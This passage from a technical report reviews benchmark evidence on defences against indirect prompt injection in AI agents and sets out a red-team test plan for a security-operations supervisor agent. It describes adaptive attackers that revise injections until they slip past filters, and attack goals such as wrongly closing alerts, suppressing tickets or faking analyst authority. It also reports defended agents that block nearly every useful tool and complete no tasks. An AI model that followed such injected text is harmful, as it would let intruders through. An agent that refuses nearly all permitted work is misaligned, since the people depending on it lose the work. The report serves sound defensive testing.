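| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
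| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean attack success rate about sixfold, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording aimed at the policy writer also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. They acknowledge that the 2.6% success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

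In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one, by 1.8 percentage points. That is more than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and colleagues describe it as within one. The difference is about one extra success in 72 cases, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The workspace row is also uninformative, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Without that row, the three means would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

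Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues are cautious about their results. They tested one weak model with one attack template on a small set of tasks, and the work has not been peer reviewed. They did not use automated optimisation to improve the attack. They also did not try an attack that uses only the tools the policy already allows, which they plan to study next. A SOC should worry most about this kind of attack, since a supervisor that is allowed to close alerts can close the wrong one with a permitted call.

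### An attacker that learns from its results

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AutoDojo*, with ten defences and five models. Their attacker is a language model that writes an injection, receives its success rate and revises it, for six rounds per goal. It has no access to the internals of the agent or the defence. The test used 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's four settings. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

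| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The PIGuard filter removes sentences it classifies as injections. It stopped every fixed attack on every model, but the adaptive attacker got past it by writing ordinary-looking data with no obvious instruction. The detectors that failed in the study by Nasr and colleagues did so in the same general way.

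The other four defences restrict what the agent may do, and they resisted attacks much better. DRIFT was the weakest of the four against adaptive attacks. It plans in advance but uses a model to judge later changes, and the adaptive attacker at least doubled its failure rate on all five models. ROPE, developed by some of the benchmark's researchers, blocks a call if a sensitive value came from untrusted content. CaMeL did best, with no more than 1.8% of attacks succeeding on any model, but it completed only 26% to 53% of tasks, far below the 77% its developers reported with o3.

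CaMeL's 1.8% consists of seven cases, all with GPT-5.4-mini in the travel setting. The count was the same for the fixed and the adaptive attack, so better wording evidently made no difference. Ma and colleagues do not say what happened in these cases. The attacks may have changed only the agent's text, which CaMeL does not try to prevent, or they may have exploited a gap in the policy.

These results are the best evidence in this report that architectural defences differ in kind from filters, but the attacker was weaker than the one a designer should plan for. It knew the general families of defence but not which defence it faced. For Progent and DRIFT, it also practised against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, so Ma and colleagues treat those rates as lower bounds. They report no margins of error. A real attacker would use whichever of the fixed and adaptive attacks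 worked better, but Ma and colleagues made this one produce new text each time, which explains some of the cases where the adaptive attack did worse.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests specify everything, some leave a detail, such as an amount, to be read from a document, and some leave the action to the document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. With no defence, attacks generally succeeded most often on the last kind. Investigating an alert resembles that kind of task because the evidence is supposed to determine the response.

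Progent mostly resisted attacks on these open tasks too, except when DeepSeek-v4-Flash ran the agent. The adaptive attack then succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases where the action was open (20.8%) and in under 4% of the others. The sample is small, but a SOC should include many open-ended investigations in its own tests.

### Tasks that change as they run

AgentDyn tests whether a defended agent can still work when the plan has to change. It has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software development and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

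| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it writes its whole program before it receives any results. Progent can change its permissions during a task, but with so many tools it often grants the wrong permissions. Li and colleagues found that these errors build up over a long task until Progent blocks almost every useful tool.

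An agent that completes no tasks is a poor demonstration of security, and in a SOC its inaction would help the intruder. Low utility does not guarantee safety either. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed only 5.0% of the tasks, and the fixed attack still succeeded in 31.0% of cases.

AgentDyn may be too strict a test of these designs, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything, whereas a SOC could have an analyst approve a new step. A SOC also has few tools and many repetitive alerts, so its common cases are more like AgentDojo's tasks, though its deeper investigations are more like AgentDyn's. AgentDyn's attack success rates are less informative than its utility scores, because it uses a fixed set of attacks that Li and colleagues consider weak against the newest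 models.

### Adapted versions need their own tests

A published result applies to the system its developers built. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that run shell commands. The simplified version kept CaMeL's idea of a policy fixed by the user's request but left out its interpreter and checked only the commands. Across five models, with 200 cases for each combination, neither defence clearly reduced attack success. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, not the original designs. The result still suggests that a vendor's description of a product as "CaMeL-style" is very weak evidence of its security without a test of that product.

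Adding a model-based check to a sound architecture may not help much. The version of CaMeL in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* relies on a model to read the screen, so its developers added redundant checks on what that model reported. When they attacked this design, a fake cookie banner and a manipulated image both got past the checks. The strongest check also increased the token overhead from 1.88 to 6.57 times. Designers should run this kind of test, in which the people who know the defence best choose attacks to suit it.

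### A test plan for the web-server supervisor

Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy. He may optimise his wording against the deployed monitor, forge the apparent source of data, try to deceive the person who endorses it, and look for side channels. For the supervisor, the testers can go through the inputs from the threat model and give the attacker a goal for each:

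| Input | Outcome the testers try to cause |
|---|---|
| Log fields that visitors write | A wrong closure, or a ticket that leaves out the attack |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | A block on the payment provider |
| Tool descriptions and outputs | An investigation that stops early |
| Stored memory | A wrong decision in a later case |
| Reports from other agents | An action by the response agent that the evidence does not support |
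| Text pasted by an analyst | A call that appears to have the analyst's authority |
| Scan calendar and partner list | An entry that an outsider managed to add |
| The approval screen | An approval that a fully informed analyst would refuse |

Testers should run each case three ways: without injected text, with the text but no defence, and with both. The first run shows which mistakes the model makes by itself. The second shows whether the attack could have worked without the defence, and in the workspace row of the Progent retest it could not.

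The results need separate scores for blocking a partner and for suppression, because thousands of failed attempts at blocking could hide a high rate of suppression in a single average.

| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful action | Blocks and isolations that the attacker chose |
| Leak | Secrets that reach an outsider, including through the presence or timing of a call |
| Suppression | Attacks left with no open alert, or missing from the ticket |
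| Legitimate work | Cases handled correctly, and the approvals each one needed |
| Delay | Time from the alert to containment |
| Uncontained refusals | Attacks still running after the monitor refused a call or rejected a report |

The report should give the number of attacks contained alongside the containment time, because a faster system can contain fewer attacks. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 for analysts who reviewed every alert. But the automatic system contained 17 attacks, while the analysts contained 32, and 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity.

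The last score captures the failure in the PocketAgents trials, where the dispatcher correctly rejected malformed reports but the attacker still took the files. A test that counted only forbidden actions would have recorded those trials as successes for the defence.

Some test cases should stay hidden from the designers until the design is final. Canale built a complete system in which a fixed policy limited which alerts Gemini 4 could close. In the first three simulated networks, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict, and it missed none of them. In three new networks, generated after he had finalised the configuration, the model missed four. The detection rules generalised less well. The whole system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

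### What zero failures means

Suppose the testers attack 300 alerts and the supervisor wrongly closes none of them. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

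With 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%. If attackers target 10,000 alerts in a year, a system with a perfect score in this test could still wrongly close about 100 of them.

| Independent trials without a success | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Wrong closures in 10,000 attacked alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 3,500 |
| 25 | 11% | 1,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first two rows match results from Canale's complete system. That system lost none of the 7 attacks that an adaptive attacker targeted and, in the first networks, none of the 25 attacks that depended on the model. The four losses in the new networks are unsurprising given a limit of 11%.

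Trials are also rarely independent. If the 300 trials consist of 20 injected texts on 15 alerts each, and success depends mainly on the text, the test provides little more information than 20 trials would, so the limit is closer to 14% than 1%. Repeating the same cases adds even less information. The three runs in the Progent retest show that its results are repeatable, but they all used the same tasks and attack template, so their small standard deviations don't measure how the defence would perform against other attacks.

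Even with perfectly independent trials, the 1% limit applies only to future attacks that resemble those in the test, as if both were drawn at random from the same collection. An adaptive attacker instead discards the texts that fail and keeps looking for one that works, which he can then reuse. If one text in a hundred would deceive the supervisor every time, the testers' 300 random texts have a 5% chance of including none of these. An attacker who finds one can use it to get all 10,000 alerts closed.

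In AutoDojo, PIGuard let through none of the 389 fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. If the cases were independent, that would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.8%. After six rounds of revision per goal, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases (about 109).

Random testing gives a useful estimate of how often the supervisor makes ordinary mistakes, such as closing a real alert that nobody has tampered with. For attacks, the team must report the success rate along with what the attacker knew, what feedback he received, how many attempts he made and whether he could reuse a text that worked, because an attacker with more of these advantages may succeed more often. The team should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the policy, because a text that failed against the old version may work against the new one.
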